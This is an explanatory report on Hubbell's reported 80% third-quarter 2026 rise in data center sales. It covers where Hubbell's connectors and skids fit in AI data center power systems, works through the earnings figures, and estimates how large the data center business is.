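# Hubbell's reported 80% rise in sales to data centers in 2026

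## What Hubbell sells and where it goes in a data center

Hubbell Incorporated is an American manufacturer of electrical equipment for power grids and buildings. On October 27, 2026, its chief executive, Gerben Bakker, told investors that third-quarter sales to data centers had risen more than 80% from a year earlier (Wilder, 2026, *Hubbell Q3 Earnings Call Highlights*). Companies that build data centers for artificial intelligence (AI) buy a lot of electrical equipment, so a supplier's sales can be a rough gauge of construction. The gauge's accuracy depends first on what the supplier sells and where in the building it goes.

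Hubbell was founded in 1888 and has its headquarters in Shelton, Connecticut. At the end of 2025 it had about 18,000 employees and more than 75 brands, according to its *Form 10-K*, the annual report it files with US securities regulators. It had sales of $5.8 billion that year across two segments. Utility Solutions, with $3.7 billion, sells to companies that run electricity grids. Electrical Solutions, with $2.1 billion, sells components that connect, protect and distribute power inside buildings and factories. Data centers are one of that segment's markets, along with light and heavy industry, other non-residential buildings and renewable energy.

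Both segments sell mainly through distributors, so Hubbell may not always know which building a plug ends up in. Data centers also create demand in both segments, since a utility that strengthens a substation to serve a data center may buy the parts from Utility Solutions. Hubbell's managers discuss data center growth as part of Electrical Solutions, so the 80% figure probably excludes those grid parts.

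Four financial terms recur in what follows:

- Year-on-year growth is the change from the same period one year earlier.
- Organic growth is sales growth without the sales that newly acquired companies bring in, such as those of NSI Industries, which Hubbell bought in June 2026; it still includes price rises.
- Backlog is the value of orders that a company has received but not yet delivered.
- The book-to-bill ratio is orders received divided by sales in the same period, and above 1 the backlog grows.

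Hubbell's backlog rose from $1.90 billion at the end of 2024 to $2.16 billion at the end of 2025, or about four and a half months of sales. Most of its revenue, though, comes from goods it keeps in stock or can make quickly. Bakker said orders in the first quarter of 2026 were close to 1.2 times sales (*Q1 2026 · Earnings Call Transcript*, 2026).

### From the grid to the rack

Electricity passes through a chain of equipment before it reaches a server. Designs differ, but the usual order is this:

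1. A transmission line brings power at high voltage, because a given amount of power then needs less current and loses less energy on the way. At a substation, transformers lower the voltage and switches let crews isolate a line. Hubbell makes many of the parts: insulators, which hold live conductors away from the steelwork; arresters, which divert lightning surges into the ground; bushings, the insulated collars through which a conductor enters a transformer; and connectors and switches. Bakker told analysts in April 2026 that its products cover 85% to 90% of the material on a transmission line.

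2. Transformers at the site lower the voltage again, to a level such as 480 or 415 volts. Hubbell's annual report lists bushings and connectors among its main products, but no large transformers.

3. Switchgear, meaning cabinets of circuit breakers and switches, splits the supply into branches and cuts off any branch that develops a fault. Hubbell's modular power skids belong around this point in the chain. A skid is a frame or enclosure on which factory workers have already mounted and wired distribution equipment, so that crews at the site only have to set it down and connect it. Hubbell's *Data Centers*, an overview for buyers, advertises up to 30% less time before a building earns revenue.

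4. Backup power covers failures of the grid. Batteries in an uninterruptible power supply carry the load for the first moments, until generators start. Hubbell offers "power quality" products for data centers, but names neither generators nor battery systems in that overview.

5. Power distribution units, which are floor-standing cabinets, divide the supply among the rows of servers, often by way of a smaller breaker cabinet called a remote power panel. Some builders hang busway over the rows instead. Busway is a metal casing with conducting bars inside, and electricians can attach a tap-off box at almost any point along it. Hubbell sells equipment for the stretch between the remote power panel and the rack.

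6. A power whip, a flexible cable, runs from the panel or the busway to the rack. Here Hubbell sells the plugs, receptacles and connectors.

7. Inside the rack, one common arrangement is a rack power distribution unit, a long strip of outlets into which the servers plug. The other uses power shelves, which turn alternating current into direct current at about 50 volts and pass it to the servers through a copper bar at the back. NVIDIA, the largest designer of AI chips, offers its DGX B300 server in a version for each. Hubbell makes the outlet strips.

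Hubbell sells smaller parts that are installed throughout a data center, including grounding connectors, steel boxes, conduit fittings and underground enclosures (Hubbell, 2023). It also sells the copper and fiber cabling that carries data.

So Hubbell takes part in nearly every stage, mostly with components. Other companies supply the large machines (generators, battery systems, big transformers). The main exception is Hubbell's skid business. Joe Capozzoli, the chief financial officer, told analysts in April 2026 that skids made up roughly half of the company's data center exposure, and that orders already filled the year and left little spare capacity. The other half was short-cycle components, for which Hubbell was adding capacity every quarter. When Bakker explained the third-quarter growth in October, he named wiring devices and pin-and-sleeve connectors, which belong to the component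 half.

### Wiring devices and pin-and-sleeve connectors

A wiring device is a plug, receptacle, connector or switch that joins equipment to a building's wiring. A household plug has flat blades, and only friction holds them in the socket. A locking plug, which Hubbell sells as Twist-Lock, has curved blades, and the user twists it into place so that it can't be pulled out by accident. Data centers use both kinds, but neither suits the heaviest loads.

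Builders use pin-and-sleeve connectors for those. Round metal pins on the plug slide into metal tubes in the receptacle, and a thick housing surrounds the joint. Hubbell's specification sheet *IEC Pin and Sleeve* describes solid one-piece pins, a watertight seal where the cable enters, and contacts that meet in a fixed order. The order matters because server equipment often draws power between one live conductor and the neutral, at 240 volts. If the live conductors connected before the neutral, some of that equipment could briefly receive up to 415 volts.

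The type that matters most for server racks has five contacts: three live conductors, one neutral and one protective ground. Hubbell lists it for 240/415-volt supplies in sizes of 30/32, 60/63 and 100/125 amps. Each pair of amp figures gives the North American and international ratings. One plug can be certified for both, so a company that builds in both markets can stock a single part. The housing is flame-resistant plastic.

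These are ordinary products that other companies also sell. Eaton, a larger electrical manufacturer, sells pin-and-sleeve and locking devices for data centers under its Arrow Hart brand. In December 2025, Hubbell tried to set itself apart with PowerGain, a line of plug-in parts that covers the whole stretch from the remote power panel to the server and handles up to 200 amps. According to Hubbell's *High Power Made Easy*, the line combines high-amperage pin-and-sleeve connectors with single-pole connectors. Each single-pole connector carries only one conductor, so installers can route conductors separately through a crowded cabinet.

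The choice between them depends largely on current. Hubbell's *PowerGain™ High-Power PDUs* (2026), an April order sheet for rack distribution units, lists a pin-and-sleeve plug for every 60-amp model. At 100 and 125 amps, the buyer can choose pin-and-sleeve, single-pole connectors or Hubbell's own slim flat plug. Pin-and-sleeve is no longer offered at 175 amps, and at 200 amps single-pole connectors are the only option. Bakker credited pin-and-sleeve connectors with much of the growth, but in this range they have an upper current limit, which AI racks are approaching.

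### How many feeds a rack needs

Take one feed, meaning one cable with its own breaker and connector, at 415 volts and 60 amps in three phases. American practice loads a circuit continuously to only 80% of its rating, which leaves 48 amps. The power it can carry is

√3 × 415 volts × 48 amps ≈ 34,500 watts, or 34.5 kilowatts.

The √3 appears because 415 volts is the voltage between two live conductors, while the voltage between one live conductor and neutral is 415/√3, or about 240 volts. Three circuits of 240 volts and 48 amps give the same answer. A rack distribution unit typically splits a three-phase supply into three such single-phase circuits, as NVIDIA's *Electrical Specifications* describes. The formula assumes that equipment draws current in step with the voltage, which modern server power supplies very nearly do.

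Hubbell's figures are consistent with the 80% rule. Its largest rack unit is rated at 200 amps, and 80% of that is 160 amps. At 415 volts, √3 × 415 × 160 comes to 115 kilowatts, the maximum Hubbell advertises.

A rack of ordinary servers that draws 10 kilowatts can run on one 30-amp feed instead of a 60-amp one, because a 30-amp feed loaded to 24 amps carries 17.3 kilowatts. To keep the rack running when one feed fails, the operator needs two, each able to carry the full 10 kilowatts alone.

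An AI rack can need several feeds. NVIDIA's GB300 NVL72 packs 72 AI chips into one cabinet. Lenovo builds a version, and its product guide, updated in May 2026, lists the power as 135 kilowatts, with peaks up to 155. At 34.5 kilowatts per feed, the rack needs four feeds for the rated load and five for the peak, or eight and ten with a duplicate supply.

The hardware comes close to this. Lenovo sells the rack with six power shelves, or eight in the version with redundant power. Each shelf delivers up to 33 kilowatts, and Lenovo specifies a three-phase, 60-amp input for a shelf of that size. With a few percent added for conversion losses, one shelf at full output needs almost exactly the capacity of one 34.5-kilowatt feed. Six shelves leave one spare even at the peak.

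The eight-shelf version of the GB300 has less backup power than its shelf count suggests. In the preceding GB200 model, NVIDIA describes eight shelves as two full sets, either of which can run the rack. Four shelves deliver 132 kilowatts, comfortably more than the 120 or so that rack needs. The GB300's rated load is slightly above 132 kilowatts and its peak is well above it, so a rack that lost one set of four at full load would probably have to slow down.

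NVIDIA says its next design, the Vera Rubin NVL72, is already in full production. Supermicro's *DCBBS Blueprints for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72* sizes the liquid cooling at 227 kilowatts per rack. Nearly all the electricity a server uses turns into heat, so that figure should be close to the rack's maximum power, though it may include some margin. Such a rack would need seven 60-amp feeds, or fourteen with a duplicate supply.

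Manufacturers have chosen bigger feeds instead. GIGABYTE's *AI DLC Rack NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72* has four power shelves of 110 kilowatts each. Flex's datasheet for a shelf of that size, *Power shelf for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026), shows two input cords per shelf and allows whips of up to 96 amps. If a cord can carry 96 amps continuously, it delivers 69 kilowatts at 415 volts. Four cords are then enough for 227 kilowatts, and four more duplicate them. The total of eight matches four shelves with two cords each.

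| Rack | Power | Size of feed at 415 volts | Feeds, single supply | Feeds, duplicate supply | Feeds per megawatt, duplicate supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary servers | 10 kW | 30 A (17.3 kW) | 1 | 2 | 200 |
| GB300 NVL72, rated load | 135 kW | 60 A (34.5 kW) | 4 | 8 | 59 |
| GB300 NVL72, peak | 155 kW | 60 A (34.5 kW) | 5 | 10 | 65 |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 227 kW | 60 A (34.5 kW) | 7 | 14 | 62 |
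| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 227 kW | 96 A continuous (69 kW) | 4 | 8 | 35 |

The voltage can also vary. Data Centre Magazine (2026) described a reference design that supplies Vera Rubin racks at 480 volts. At that voltage, a 60-amp feed carries 39.9 kilowatts, about 16% more, so a builder can use fewer feeds.

### Connector value per megawatt

Each AI rack needs many heavy connectors, so it is good for a connector maker. But builders plan data centers in megawatts, and a megawatt that once powered 100 ordinary racks powers only seven or eight GB300 racks.

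With a duplicate supply, a megawatt of 10-kilowatt racks takes 200 feeds of 30 amps, while a megawatt of GB300 racks takes 59 feeds of 60 amps, as the last column of the table shows. Switching to Vera Rubin racks at the same feed size barely changes the count, since both racks use nearly all of what their feeds can carry. Larger feeds lower the count, to 35 in the 96-amp case.

Whether Hubbell earns more or less per megawatt therefore depends on price. For connector revenue per megawatt to stay level, the 60-amp connector would have to sell for 3.4 times as much as the 30-amp one, and the 96-amp connector for 5.7 times as much. If prices rose only in proportion to the current carried, which is twice as high for the 60-amp connector and four times as high for the 96-amp one, revenue per megawatt would fall by about 40% and 30% respectively.

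However, that fall has more to do with unused capacity than with density, because the 10-kilowatt rack leaves two-fifths of its feed unused. A 17-kilowatt rack fills a 30-amp feed, and moving from racks of that size to GB300 racks takes about half as many connectors, each rated for twice the current. If connector prices are proportional to current, total spending on connectors stays about the same.

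Value per megawatt could rise for three reasons. Large connectors may cost more per amp than small ones, because fewer firms make them and certification is demanding. PowerGain also replaces hardwired joints, where an electrician fixes the cable directly to the equipment, so Hubbell can sell connectors where it previously had none to sell. Single-pole connectors increase the number of parts, because each conductor needs its own.

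Other factors reduce it. A rack with power shelves doesn't need the outlet strips that Hubbell makes to feed the servers. The connector on the shelf may also come from another company. Flex, for example, specifies one from BizLink, a cable and connector manufacturer, or an NVIDIA-approved equivalent. Pin-and-sleeve connectors can still be used at the other end of the whip, at the panel or the busway.

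In its product announcement, *PowerGain* (2025), Hubbell promises customers fewer cable runs and connection points, and a lower total cost of ownership. A supplier can still gain if it wins the order, even if each project needs fewer connectors. But denser racks alone are no reason to expect connector sales to grow faster than the megawatts under construction. Faster growth has to come from higher prices or from more of Hubbell's products in each project.

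### The planned move to 800 volts of direct current

NVIDIA plans to distribute power in later racks at 800 volts of direct current, instead of the roughly 50 volts inside today's racks. The higher voltage reduces the current needed, which allows thinner copper and smaller losses. One megawatt requires about 18,500 amps at 54 volts, but only 1,250 at 800 volts. Wccftech, a hardware news site, reported that at 54 volts, the power shelves for a megawatt-scale rack of NVIDIA's coming Kyber type would take up to 64 rack units, leaving no room for the computers. In 2025 NVIDIA exhibited an alternative, an 800-volt "sidecar" power cabinet that stands beside the rack.

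Which connectors a data center needs depends on where it converts alternating current to direct current. If a sidecar cabinet converts the power, the building's wiring can stay largely as it is. Heavy alternating-current feeds, with pin-and-sleeve or similar connectors, would run to the sidecar instead of the rack, and a new kind of connector would join the two cabinets. If builders convert the power further upstream, for a whole row or hall at once, there are no alternating-current connectors near the racks.

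The five-contact plug would not suit an 800-volt direct-current system. A simple direct-current circuit needs two live conductors and a ground, and the connectors described above are rated for 240/415 volts of alternating current. Direct current is also harder to interrupt. Alternating current drops to zero 100 or 120 times a second, which helps put out the arc that forms when someone pulls a plug under load. Direct current does not drop to zero this way, so an 800-volt connector needs a way to ensure the current has stopped before the contacts separate.

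All the rack units in Hubbell's April 2026 order sheet run on three-phase alternating current. The change would therefore lead buyers to reconsider who supplies the products that Bakker credited in October. It has little effect on sales in the third quarter of 2026, because NVIDIA's racks at that time still took alternating current at the shelf.

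## What Hubbell reported on October 27, 2026

The rise of more than 80% in data center sales that Bakker announced is for July to September 2026, compared with the same three months of 2025. Wilder said the growth was organic, so it excludes the sales of newly acquired NSI Industries but includes the effect of price rises.

Two days later Utility Dive, a news site for the power industry, covered the call in Emma Penrod's *Data center purchases of electrical equipment up 80% since 2025* (2026). Penrod wrote that Hubbell's sales to data centers rose more than 80%, which matches Bakker's statement. The headline is much broader. Although it names Hubbell at the end as the source of the figure, someone who reads only the headline could easily think Hubbell was describing the whole market.

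### How the headline differs from the statement

Hubbell makes only some of the electrical equipment that data centers need. Morningstar's *HUBB*, an investment research profile, says the company deliberately avoids large electrical equipment, where global manufacturers dominate, and commodity goods such as wire and cable. Data center builders spend heavily on both, but Hubbell's sales don't indicate how much.

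Even for the products it does make, Hubbell's sales can grow faster than the market. Suppose data centers spend $100 million on one kind of connector in the first year and $150 million in the second, while one supplier's share goes from 5% to 6%. The supplier's sales rise 80%, from $5 million to $9 million, while the market grows 50%. Bakker spoke of "accelerated data center penetration", so he evidently thought Hubbell's sales were growing faster than its customers' spending.

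The words "since 2025" are also loose. A reader could take them to mean growth since the end of 2025, or growth over the average for that year, and neither is what Bakker gave. The difference can be large when sales are rising this fast. If sales grew at a steady rate that came to 80% over four quarters, they would rise about 16% each quarter. The third quarter of 2026 would then be:

- 80% above the third quarter of 2025, which is the comparison Bakker made;
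- about 55% above the fourth quarter of 2025;
- about 91% above the average quarter of 2025.

Actual growth was probably less even than this, so the last two figures are only illustrations.

Finally, the headline refers to purchases, while Hubbell reported sales. A manufacturer normally records a sale when the goods pass to the customer, often at shipment or delivery. If a builder orders a power skid in September for delivery in spring, the order goes into Hubbell's backlog and adds nothing to third-quarter sales. Hubbell can also record sales of plugs and receptacles before any data center buys them, because a distributor that expects a busy year may stock up early. The quarter's sales therefore include equipment that builders ordered months earlier and may include parts that they have not yet decided to buy.

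Sales through distributors are also hard to trace to a particular building. If Hubbell got better at tracing them during the year, some of the reported growth could come from more complete counting. There is no sign that this happened, but an outsider can't rule it out from the percentage alone.

### A figure from an earnings call

Large American companies report results every three months. They usually publish a press release and then hold an earnings call, in which managers read prepared remarks and take questions from analysts at banks and investment firms. Hubbell (2025) announced a call for the same day it released its results for the third quarter of 2025, and said the public could listen live or hear a replay afterwards.

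Independent auditors check a company's accounts, but not what its managers say on a call. Each year they test the company's records and give an opinion on whether its financial statements are fairly presented. Their quarterly review is lighter and consists mainly of questioning managers and comparing figures. US securities law still forbids executives to mislead investors on a call, just as it does in writing, so Bakker had a strong reason to give a figure he could defend.

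The accounts would be only a partial check on the 80% figure, because an auditor can confirm Electrical Solutions' sales without assessing how much of them went to data centers. A company can also change how it defines a number it mentions on a call, or stop mentioning the number when growth slows.

The written results probably did not include the 80% figure. *Hubbell Q3 2026* (2026), a summary by the financial news site 24/7 Wall St. based on Hubbell's regulatory filing, appeared at 8:05 that morning, 35 minutes after the scheduled release. It attributes the growth of Electrical Solutions to data center demand, gains in content and added capacity, but gives no growth rate for data centers. A short summary might omit such a figure, but this one credits a "Datacenter Boom" in its title, and an 80% rise would have been an obvious number to include. Wilder and Penrod both took their figures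 from the call.

### Sales and profit in the quarter

Hubbell's total sales were $1.873 billion, up 25% from $1.502 billion a year earlier. Slightly more than half of the increase came from acquisitions. The figures in the last column of this table come from applying the reported growth rates to the previous year's sales, so they could be off by several million dollars.

| | Sales, third quarter of 2026 | Growth | Organic growth | Growth from acquisitions | Sales added organically |
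|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electrical Solutions | $845 million | 51% | 22% | 29 points | about $123 million |
| Utility Solutions | $1.03 billion | 9% | 5% | 4 points | about $47 million |
| Hubbell | $1.873 billion | 25% | 11% | 13 points | about $170 million |

Electrical Solutions brought in 37% of Hubbell's sales in the third quarter of 2025. A year later, it accounted for nearly 75% of the company's organic growth. Hubbell had reported organic growth of 3% for the 2025 quarter and named Electrical Solutions among the strong performers, so the company as a whole was not rebounding from a slump.

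Of the segment's 51% growth, 29 percentage points came from NSI, whose sales were not in Hubbell's accounts a year earlier, although the full title of the 24/7 Wall St. summary attributes the entire jump to the data center boom. The segment's existing business grew 22%, and data centers were only one part of that. Wilder reports strong demand from light industry, electricity transmission and distribution, and renewable energy, and solid demand from other non-residential buildings. Heavy industry remained soft, and 24/7 Wall St. also lists housing as a weak market.

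Adjusted operating profit in Electrical Solutions grew faster than sales, rising 80% to $210 million. This 80% is separate from the 80% rise in sales to data centers. The adjustment leaves out certain costs, mainly from acquisitions. Adjusted operating profit was 24.8% of the segment's sales, four percentage points more than a year earlier. Hubbell put this down to higher volume, NSI, higher prices, productivity measures and a net benefit from tariffs. Higher prices therefore contributed to the segment's 22% organic growth, and they may have contributed to the rise in data center sales too.

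Companywide adjusted operating profit rose 33% to $477 million, or 25.5% of sales. Capozzoli cautioned that the third quarter is usually Hubbell's best of the year for both sales and margins, so multiplying its results by four would likely overstate a full year. This seasonal pattern doesn't distort the 80% rise in data center sales, which compares the third quarter with the same quarter a year earlier.

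### Weaker growth in Utility Solutions

Utility Solutions grew 5% organically. Of its two parts, grid infrastructure (equipment for lines and substations) grew 8% and grid automation (which includes electricity meters) shrank 4%.

Hubbell's managers blamed the meter business for the decline. Bakker said that an outside firm that builds products for Hubbell had been unable to get a component, which slowed production. About $15 million of sales moved from the third quarter into the fourth. By the time of the call, production was back to normal, and managers expected to clear up the problem by the end of the year.

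The growth rates imply that grid automation had sales of about $240 million in the third quarter of 2025, roughly a quarter of Utility Solutions. The $15 million in delayed sales is about 6% of that, though it is small beside Hubbell's total sales. Without the delay, grid automation would have grown by around 2%, and Utility Solutions as a whole by between 6% and 7%.

According to Wilder, Bakker attributed the shortage to one supplier's failure to obtain one part, which Wilder does not name. Data centers compete with utilities for some electrical parts, but Wilder reports nothing from Bakker about who else wanted this one, so the explanation doesn't support linking the shortage to data centers.

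Substation sales rose, but by less than Hubbell had expected, because it lacked the factory space to make more control houses, the prefabricated buildings that hold a substation's protection and control equipment. Hubbell is expanding its factory space, but the new capacity came later than planned. Demand for other substation products looked healthy. The protection and control equipment business had double-digit growth, helped by orders for substation switching products. Backlogs increased in transmission, distribution and substations.

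Penrod summed up the quarter as soaring demand from data centers and somewhat slower utility sales. Utility sales slowed at least partly because Hubbell had trouble making and delivering goods. The company said utilities were still planning projects to meet growing demand for electricity and to strengthen their grids against damage.

### New forecasts for 2026 and 2027

In October, Hubbell raised its July forecast for 2026 organic growth in Electrical Solutions from 12–14% to 17–18%. It lowered its forecast for Utility Solutions from 7–9% to 6–7%.

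The two forecast changes partly offset each other. Electrical Solutions had sales of $2.1 billion in 2025, and the midpoint of its forecast rose by 4.5 percentage points, or about $95 million. Utility Solutions had sales of $3.7 billion, and its midpoint fell by 1.5 points, or about $56 million. Together, the changes add only about $40 million to Hubbell's expected organic sales, less than 1% of its annual total. Hubbell now expects sales to grow 10% to 11% organically and 18% to 19% with acquisitions included.

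The meter shortage can't explain the lower utility forecast, because the delayed $15 million won't change the year's total if it arrives in the fourth quarter, as Hubbell expects. The delay in adding capacity for control houses is a more likely cause, since sales that wait for a new production line may slip into 2027. It is unclear how much of the $56 million this delay accounts for.

Capozzoli said that growth of more than 80% in sales to data centers had exceeded the company's expectations for the year. This compares one quarter with a full-year forecast, and a quarter can beat an annual rate that the full year fails to reach. But Hubbell raised its forecast for the entire segment by a wide margin at the same time, so its managers evidently did not regard the quarter as a fluke. The segment also includes sales to factories, offices and solar farms, so readers cannot calculate a new growth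 rate for data centers from its forecast.

Hubbell lowered its forecast for the year's adjusted operating margin to between 23.0% and 23.2% of sales. The shift in sales between its two segments explains almost none of the reduction. Utility Solutions earned a margin of about 26% in the third quarter, only about one percentage point more than Electrical Solutions, and the revised forecasts move about 1% of the company's sales from one segment to the other. This changes the overall margin by about 0.01 percentage points.

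Despite the lower margin, Hubbell raised its forecast for adjusted earnings per share to between $20.40 and $20.60, which would be 12% to 13% more than in 2025. Bakker said the main reason was the stronger outlook for Electrical Solutions, according to 24/7 Wall St.

The early indications for 2027 are more about profit than sales. Capozzoli expected margins in Electrical Solutions to keep rising after 2026 through new products, commercial initiatives and a simpler range of businesses. The growing utility backlogs suggest further utility sales, but they don't show when the goods will ship. InTickers' *Hubbell Incorporated (HUBB) Stock Analysis* estimates that Hubbell will publish its annual results on January 27, 2027, a date the company has not confirmed, and that investors will look for a first full forecast then.

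### The fall in the share price

Hubbell reported adjusted earnings of $5.91 per share, above the $5.75 analysts had expected, and sales about 1% above expectations. In *Hubbell Incorporated Q3 2026 Earnings*, Pawar (2026) reports that the shares still fell about 6% during trading on October 27, and attributes the fall to the new earnings forecast, which roughly matched what Wall Street already expected.

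Pawar wrote for Sci-Tech Today, a minor news site, so his claim is worth checking against other figures. He cites a market value of about $24.27 billion on the day of the results. Three days later, InTickers put it at $23.15 billion, 4.6% lower, with the shares at $438.23. If Pawar's figure dates from before the fall, the drop is about the size he describes. If it dates from afterwards, the shares kept falling for the rest of the week. Either way, they ended the week lower, but these figures aren't enough to confirm the 6% fall or the reason for it.

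Debt is another possible explanation. Nicholas Lieb, an analyst at Morningstar, titled his note that day "Acquisition Costs and Rising Debt Offset Strong Organic Growth; Shares Attractive". Hubbell had borrowed to buy companies, and its net debt rose from 28% of total capital at the end of 2025 to 51%. Adjusted operating profit, which Hubbell calculates before interest, rose 33%, but adjusted earnings per share rose only 14%. Interest on the new debt probably explains much of the gap. A higher tax rate may explain some of it, because an unusually low rate had raised earnings in the same quarter of 2025.

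Unadjusted earnings, which include the acquisition costs, rose less than 4%, from $4.77 to $4.94 per share. The gap between adjusted and unadjusted earnings widened from 40 cents to 97 cents per share in a year. Lieb still considered the shares attractive despite the debt.

None of these explanations involves doubt about the data center figure. A share price changes when the whole company's prospects differ from what investors had assumed, and by October 2026 they had good reason to assume that data center sales were growing fast.

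## How large the data center business is and why it grew

An 80% rise could take sales from $10 million to $18 million, or from $500 million to $900 million. Hubbell doesn't list data center sales in its quarterly accounts. Its *Form 10-Q* (2026) for the first quarter, a report to US securities regulators, splits Electrical Solutions into only two groups, Electrical Products and Industrial. They grew 13% and 11%, rates too close to show which group has more of the data center business. On earnings calls, though, Hubbell's managers have given enough growth rates and hints to narrow down its size.

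### Growth since late 2025

| Quarter | Growth in data center sales from a year earlier | Organic growth of Electrical Solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | more than 60% | 13% |
| First quarter of 2026 | about 40% | 11% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | about 65% | 18% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | more than 80% | 22% |

Growth slowed by about a third at the start of 2026 before it picked up again, and power skids may explain part of the dip. In the February 2026 earnings call, Capozzoli credited the strong fourth quarter partly to skid projects (transcribed in MarketBeat's *Hubbell Q4 2025 Earnings Report*, 2026). Builders probably take delivery of skids in large lots, so one project can lift a quarter and make the next look weak by comparison.

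The 80% also depends on its starting point, the third quarter of 2025. Bakker said in February that orders had begun to pick up around September 2025, particularly from data centers and utilities, so that quarter ended just as the surge began. Organic growth in the whole segment rose from 3.5% in the second quarter of 2025 to 13% in the fourth. The next quarter's growth will be measured against a higher base, because data center sales had already risen by more than 60% in the fourth quarter of 2025.

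Hubbell's managers did not expect this much growth. In February they forecast that data center sales would rise by a mid-teens percentage in 2026. They raised that forecast to more than 25% in April and to about 50% in July.

Even the July forecast of 50% growth in data center sales for 2026 now looks too low. Sales grew 40%, 65% and 80% in the first three quarters. If 2025 sales were the same in every quarter, growth would have to drop to 15% in the fourth quarter of 2026 for the full-year figure to be 50%. If the fourth quarter of 2025 was a fifth larger than the others, growth would have to drop to 21%, and sales would still have to fall by about a fifth between the third and fourth quarters of 2026.

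### Estimating the size

The segment's organic growth in dollars has two parts: the increase in data center sales and the increase in everything else. Let S be the segment's sales a year earlier and G its organic growth in dollars. Let r be the growth rate of data center sales and g the growth rate of the rest. If D stands for data center sales a year earlier, then

G = r × D + g × (S − D), which gives D = (G − g × S) / (r − g).

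In the third quarter of 2026, the segment's sales rose by about $123 million from about $559 million a year earlier, and its data center sales rose 80%. The size of the data center business a year earlier can be estimated from these figures, but the result depends on how fast the rest of the segment grew, which is unknown. If the rest didn't grow, data centers account for the whole $123 million increase, and their year-earlier sales were 123 / 0.8, or about $154 million. If the rest grew 5%, it contributed some of the increase, and the estimate falls to about $127 million.

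The same method works for the other quarters. Hubbell's *Form 10-Q* (2026) for the second quarter reports organic growth in the segment of $100.3 million, from sales of $548.8 million a year earlier. For the fourth quarter of 2025, Reuters' *Hubbell's quarterly profit rises on strong data center product demand* (2026) reports total growth of 14%, which implies year-earlier sales of about $489 million.

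| Quarter of reported growth | Segment sales a year earlier | Data center sales a year earlier, if the rest was flat | If the rest grew 5% | If the rest grew 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | $489 million | $106 million | $71 million | $29 million |
| First quarter of 2026 | $508 million | $140 million | $87 million | $17 million |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $549 million | $154 million | $121 million | $83 million |
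| Third quarter of 2026 | $559 million | $154 million | $127 million | $96 million |

The estimates vary most in the first quarter of 2026, when data center growth was only 40%, because a small change in r or g changes the estimate more when the two are close.

Bakker said in February that data centers made up "more than 10%" of the segment's sales. Hubbell put the share at about 10% at an investor conference in June, according to Quartr's *Hubbell (HUBB) 16th Annual Wells Fargo Industrials & Materials Conference summary* (2026), a digest by an investor research service.

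A remark Bakker made on the April call is consistent with this. He said that more than two-thirds of Hubbell's portfolio was exposed to growth in data centers and utilities (*Q1 2026 · Earnings Call Transcript*). Utility Solutions alone brought in 63% of first-quarter sales. If Bakker counted all of those sales in the two-thirds, data centers made up at least another 4% of the company's sales, or about $62 million, which is 11% of Electrical Solutions' sales.

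A share of 10% is therefore a lower bound, and Hubbell's forecasts give a rough upper bound. Between February and July, the company raised its forecast for data center growth in 2026 from about 15% to about 50%, or 35 percentage points, and the midpoint of its organic growth forecast for the whole segment from 5% to 13%, or eight points. If better data center sales explain all eight points, data centers made up 8/35 of the segment's sales in 2025, or about 23%. Hubbell probably raised its forecast for the rest of the segment too, since it raised its companywide estimate of price increases in April, so the true share is probably smaller.

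Applied to the third quarter of 2025, these limits give data center sales of between $56 million and $129 million. Neither end fits the other evidence well:

- With a 10% share, the rest of the segment must have grown about 8% in the first quarter of 2026, 13% in the second and 16% in the third. That would be remarkable for a group of markets that included soft heavy industry and weak housing.
- With a 23% share, the rest grew only about 5% in the third quarter. Price increases alone could account for most of that, yet managers described strong demand from light industry and renewable energy.

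The answer probably lies between the two. The middle of the range is about $90 million for the third quarter of 2025, which would have grown to roughly $160 million a year later. That is about 9% of Hubbell's total sales. The company's wording suggests a lower figure, since a manager who knew the share was close to 20% would be unlikely to call it "more than 10%".

On the middle estimate, data centers added about $72 million to quarterly sales, or nearly 60% of organic growth in the Electrical Solutions segment. Estimates of that share range from 36% to 84%, so data centers may have been the segment's main source of growth, but Hubbell's figures aren't enough to confirm it.

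Growth rates can also be erratic in a business this small. If a customer takes delivery of $9 million of skids in October instead of September, third-quarter growth on a $90 million base drops by ten percentage points.

### What the estimate assumes

The estimates above depend most on the assumption that all the sales behind the 80% belong to Electrical Solutions. Capozzoli's statement on the April call that this segment had achieved the 40% growth in data center markets supports that assumption. But Quartr's June summary also describes transmission and substation work for data centers as a significant growth area, and that work falls largely within Utility Solutions. If managers included some of it in October, the total data center business could be larger than estimated.

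The estimate depends less on how far data center sales growth exceeded 80%. If growth was 85%, the estimate that assumes a 5% rise in the rest of the segment falls from $127 million to $119 million.

The estimate also assumes that managers count data center sales the same way when they give a share as when they give a growth rate. But distributors handle much of Hubbell's trade, so a cautious manager could quote a share that covers only sales traceable to a data center and a growth rate that also includes an estimate of the rest. The 10% floor would then be too low.

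### Why organic growth excludes NSI Industries

Hubbell completed its $3.0 billion purchase of NSI Industries on June 9, 2026. NSI makes electrical fittings, connectors and products that hold and organize cables. Hubbell paid with a $900 million loan, $1.9 billion of bonds and some short-term borrowing, and placed NSI in Electrical Solutions. Penrod dates the purchase to 2025, but the largest acquisition Hubbell completed that year was DMC Power, which makes connectors for substations and transmission lines and cost about $827 million.

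Hubbell excludes an acquired business from organic growth only for the first twelve months of ownership. If Hubbell had bought NSI in June 2025, NSI's sales would have counted as organic by the third quarter of 2026, and Hubbell would not have reported the segment's 29 points of acquired growth separately.

Those 29 points come to about $162 million. Almost none of it was new demand, because NSI's customers were already buying its products before Hubbell owned the company. Hubbell's second-quarter report includes sales figures as though it had owned NSI since January 2025. Subtracting Hubbell's reported sales from those figures gives NSI sales of about $129 million in the second quarter of 2025. The same subtraction for the second quarter of 2026, plus the $35 million Hubbell recorded after June 9, gives about $145 million, a rise of 13%. NSI was growing well, but far more slowly than the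 segment's 51% rise in total sales suggests.

The 80% is an organic figure, so it should exclude NSI's sales, which could have inflated it. If a tenth of NSI's $162 million had gone to data centers, it would have added 18 points on a base of $90 million, raising growth from 80% to 98% without any builder buying more.

NSI will start to count as organic in June 2027. Any data center growth rate Hubbell reports after that will cover a different mix of products, so it won't be directly comparable with the series above.

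### How much of the growth came from prices

The 80% rise in sales includes any increase in prices. If prices rose 4%, the quantity sold rose about 73% (1.80 / 1.04 = 1.73).

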